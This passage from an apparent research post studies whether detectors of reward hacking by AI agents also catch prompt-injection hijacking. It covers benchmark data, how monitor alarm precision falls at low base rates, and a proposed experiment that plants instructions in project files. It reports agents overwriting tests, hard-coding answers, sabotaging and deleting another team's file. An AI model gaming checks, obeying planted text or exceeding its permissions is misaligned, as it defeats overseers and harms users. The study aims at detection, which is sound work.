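| How the left-out scores are combined | Average over six datasets | All predictions pooled |

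About 85% of the RH-Detect cases come from datasets where researchers prompted models to hack. These hacks may be more blatant than ones that develop during training, in which case the hacking scores are too optimistic. Injection data is often closer to real attacks. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Competitions reward attackers for finding methods that work, so these attacks may be harder to detect than attacks written in advance.

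The difference in labels is just as important. Fomin's probe should flag a malicious prompt even if the model would refuse it, whereas a hacking detector should flag a response only if the model hacked. The hacking labels aren't uniform either. In MALT, some runs that count as hacks are sabotage, which need not raise the score on any proxy.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) labelled hacks on programming problems using unit tests the agent had not seen, a language model judge, and checks for edits to the test files, and compared these methods with human review. The judge was very effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Ambiguous cases still need human review, and a detector's score probably depends most on them.

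### How many alarms would be right

About half the cases in both benchmarks are failures, but failures are probably much rarer in real use. That would not affect AUROC, but it would lower the share of alarms that are correct.

In RH-Detect, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of normal runs, and its accuracy implies that it caught about 89% of the hacks. About 98% of its alarms in the benchmark were correct. Suppose a detector with the same false-positive rate catches 90% of hacks, and 1% of 10,000 runs are hacks. It would catch 90 of the 100 hacks and wrongly flag 218 of the 9,900 normal runs, so only 90 of its 308 alarms, or 29%, would be correct.

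If hacks make up 0.1% of runs, the share of alarms that are right falls to 4%. If hacks make up 1% of runs but the detector catches only 65% of them, roughly the rate that would remain after a loss like the one on MALT and TRACE, 23% of alarms are right. If the detector catches 90% of hacks at that same 1% prevalence, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.9% for half the alarms to be right. Fomin's probe, at its standard threshold, caught 66.7% of indirect injections and flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts. If 1% of prompts contained an indirect injection, only 9% of the probe's alarms would be right.

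A detector for both failures would also be harder to use if one failure were much rarer than the other. Suppose the same 10,000 runs also included one injection, and the detector caught injections 90% of the time. Fewer than one alarm in 300 would be for an injection. Reviewers would mostly see false alarms and reward hacking, and might overlook the injection unless something else in the record distinguished it.

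### Are the same models prone to both?

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often models reward hack and how often prompt injections hijack them. The results could show whether the same models do badly on both, but the tracker doesn't test detectors.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the hacking test, which runs each model five times through each of 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Its broad definition of hacking includes crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was still using. Gray Swan (2026) says it funds these public evaluations itself, although it also runs private ones for AI developers.

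The lowest hacking rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash hacked in 62.8% of runs. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that up to 15 injection attacks compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg reports 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

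The two rankings overlap somewhat. Open models from Nvidia and Moonshot were also among those that hacked most often, and Anthropic's models did well on both tests. Google is a possible exception because it made both the most injection-resistant models and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which hacked in 62.8% of runs. But Gemini 3.8 Flash is a different model from an earlier generation, and the newer Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen hacked in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. Measuring the overlap properly would require comparing both scores for every model.

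Even a strong correlation between the rates of the two failures across models would be weak evidence of a shared signature. A developer that puts more effort into safety training may reduce both failures through separate measures. A model's average failure rate also doesn't show which of its runs went wrong.

### A direct test in both directions

The direct test is to train a detector on reward hacking and test it on manipulation, then do the reverse. A brief literature search found no study that had done this in both directions, though it could easily have missed one. Training on one of the existing benchmarks and testing on the other wouldn't show whether the two failures share a signature, because the benchmarks also differ in format, labels and the input the detector receives, so a fair test needs both failures in the same setting.

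Researchers could test for a shared signature in coding agents. They could train an agent by reinforcement learning against several flawed verifiers, without telling it to hack, and stop training while it still solved many problems honestly. The honest, hacked and injected runs should come from the same version of the agent, so that a detector can't succeed by telling models apart. The runs should also cover the same problems, and researchers should calculate AUROC separately for each problem and then average the results.

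For the manipulated runs, the researchers would plant instructions in the project's files. These runs should include some in which the agent ignores the instructions, for the same reason that Terminal-Wrench includes agents that were told to hack and didn't. Because this agent sometimes hacks unprompted, they would also need to rerun the task without the planted text to check whether the text caused the behaviour.

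If every planted instruction told the agent to replace the tests, a detector of replaced tests would transfer perfectly, but only because both failures had the same outcome. Some instructions should instead tell the agent to email out a password, delete code or add a vulnerability. The hacks should also vary, and include overwritten tests, hard-coded answers and copied solutions. Reporting results separately for matching and different outcomes would show how much of the transfer depends on a common outcome.

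Detectors for either failure should be tested on methods of hacking or manipulation that are absent from the training data. Training on a wide range of methods also makes it easier to find a shared signature if there is one. In the earlier example, both failures raised one measurement by 2 and each raised another measurement of its own by 3. A detector fitted to hacking had an AUROC of only 0.78 on manipulation. If the training set instead contained four hacking methods in equal numbers, each raising the shared measurement by 2 and a different one by 3, a detector based on the average shift would reach 0.87 on manipulation. With nine such methods it would reach 0.90, close to the 0.92 achieved by using the shared measurement alone.

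*Access* should be the same in both directions. A detector that reads activations at the end of the prompt for manipulation should read them there for hacking too, even if another position would suit hacking better. The researchers could repeat the test with different access, such as the agent's actions alone or its actions and reasoning together. If a detector transferred only when it could read the planted text, it might be recognising suspicious instructions rather than the agent's response to them.

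The normal runs should include two special groups. The first is rare but harmless behaviour, such as updating outdated tests at the user's request or following a legitimate instruction that a maintainer left for AI assistants. The second is excellent work, such as a correct solution that uses a method found in no other run. People should review this work as well as run hidden tests on it. The researchers would set the alarm threshold on ordinary runs and report the false-positive rate for each special group separately. To be 95% confident that a false-positive rate is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 independent normal runs without a false alarm.

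The table gives invented results for four possible outcomes. All the AUROCs are for methods that were absent from training.

| Conclusion | Trained on hacking, tested on manipulation | Trained on manipulation, tested on hacking | Trained on both, average over the two | Special normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared signature | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 2% |
| General novelty | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 60% |
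| Union detector only | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 3% |
| Neither | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 4% |

The special normal runs distinguish the first two outcomes. A detector that flags 60% of them is reacting to anything unusual. In the third row, training on both failures works but training on one doesn't help detect the other, so the detector has probably learned two unrelated signatures. In the fourth, even training on both doesn't help detect new methods, which suggests that each method leaves its own trace or that the detector lacks the information it needs.

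Real results would probably fall between these cases. A natural baseline for interpreting them is how well a detector trained on some hacking methods catches others. If its AUROC on those other methods is 0.95, an AUROC of 0.65 on manipulation indicates that hacking and manipulation have little in common. If the baseline is only 0.67, the same 0.65 would mean that the detector works almost as well on manipulation as on a new kind of hack. The lower baseline is plausible, since the Auditors that Beigi and colleagues trained on sycophancy did little better than chance on code gaming.

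Transfer might also work in only one direction. If a detector trained on manipulation caught hacks but one trained on hacking missed manipulation, the first detector's score would still separate both failures from normal behaviour. The second detector would presumably have learned something more specific to its own examples. An AUROC well below 0.5 would mean that the two failures move the score in opposite directions.

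Any of these results would need repeating on several models. The same kind of probe caught nearly all the InjecAgent attacks on one model and none on another, so a single success or failure could easily be specific to the model tested.
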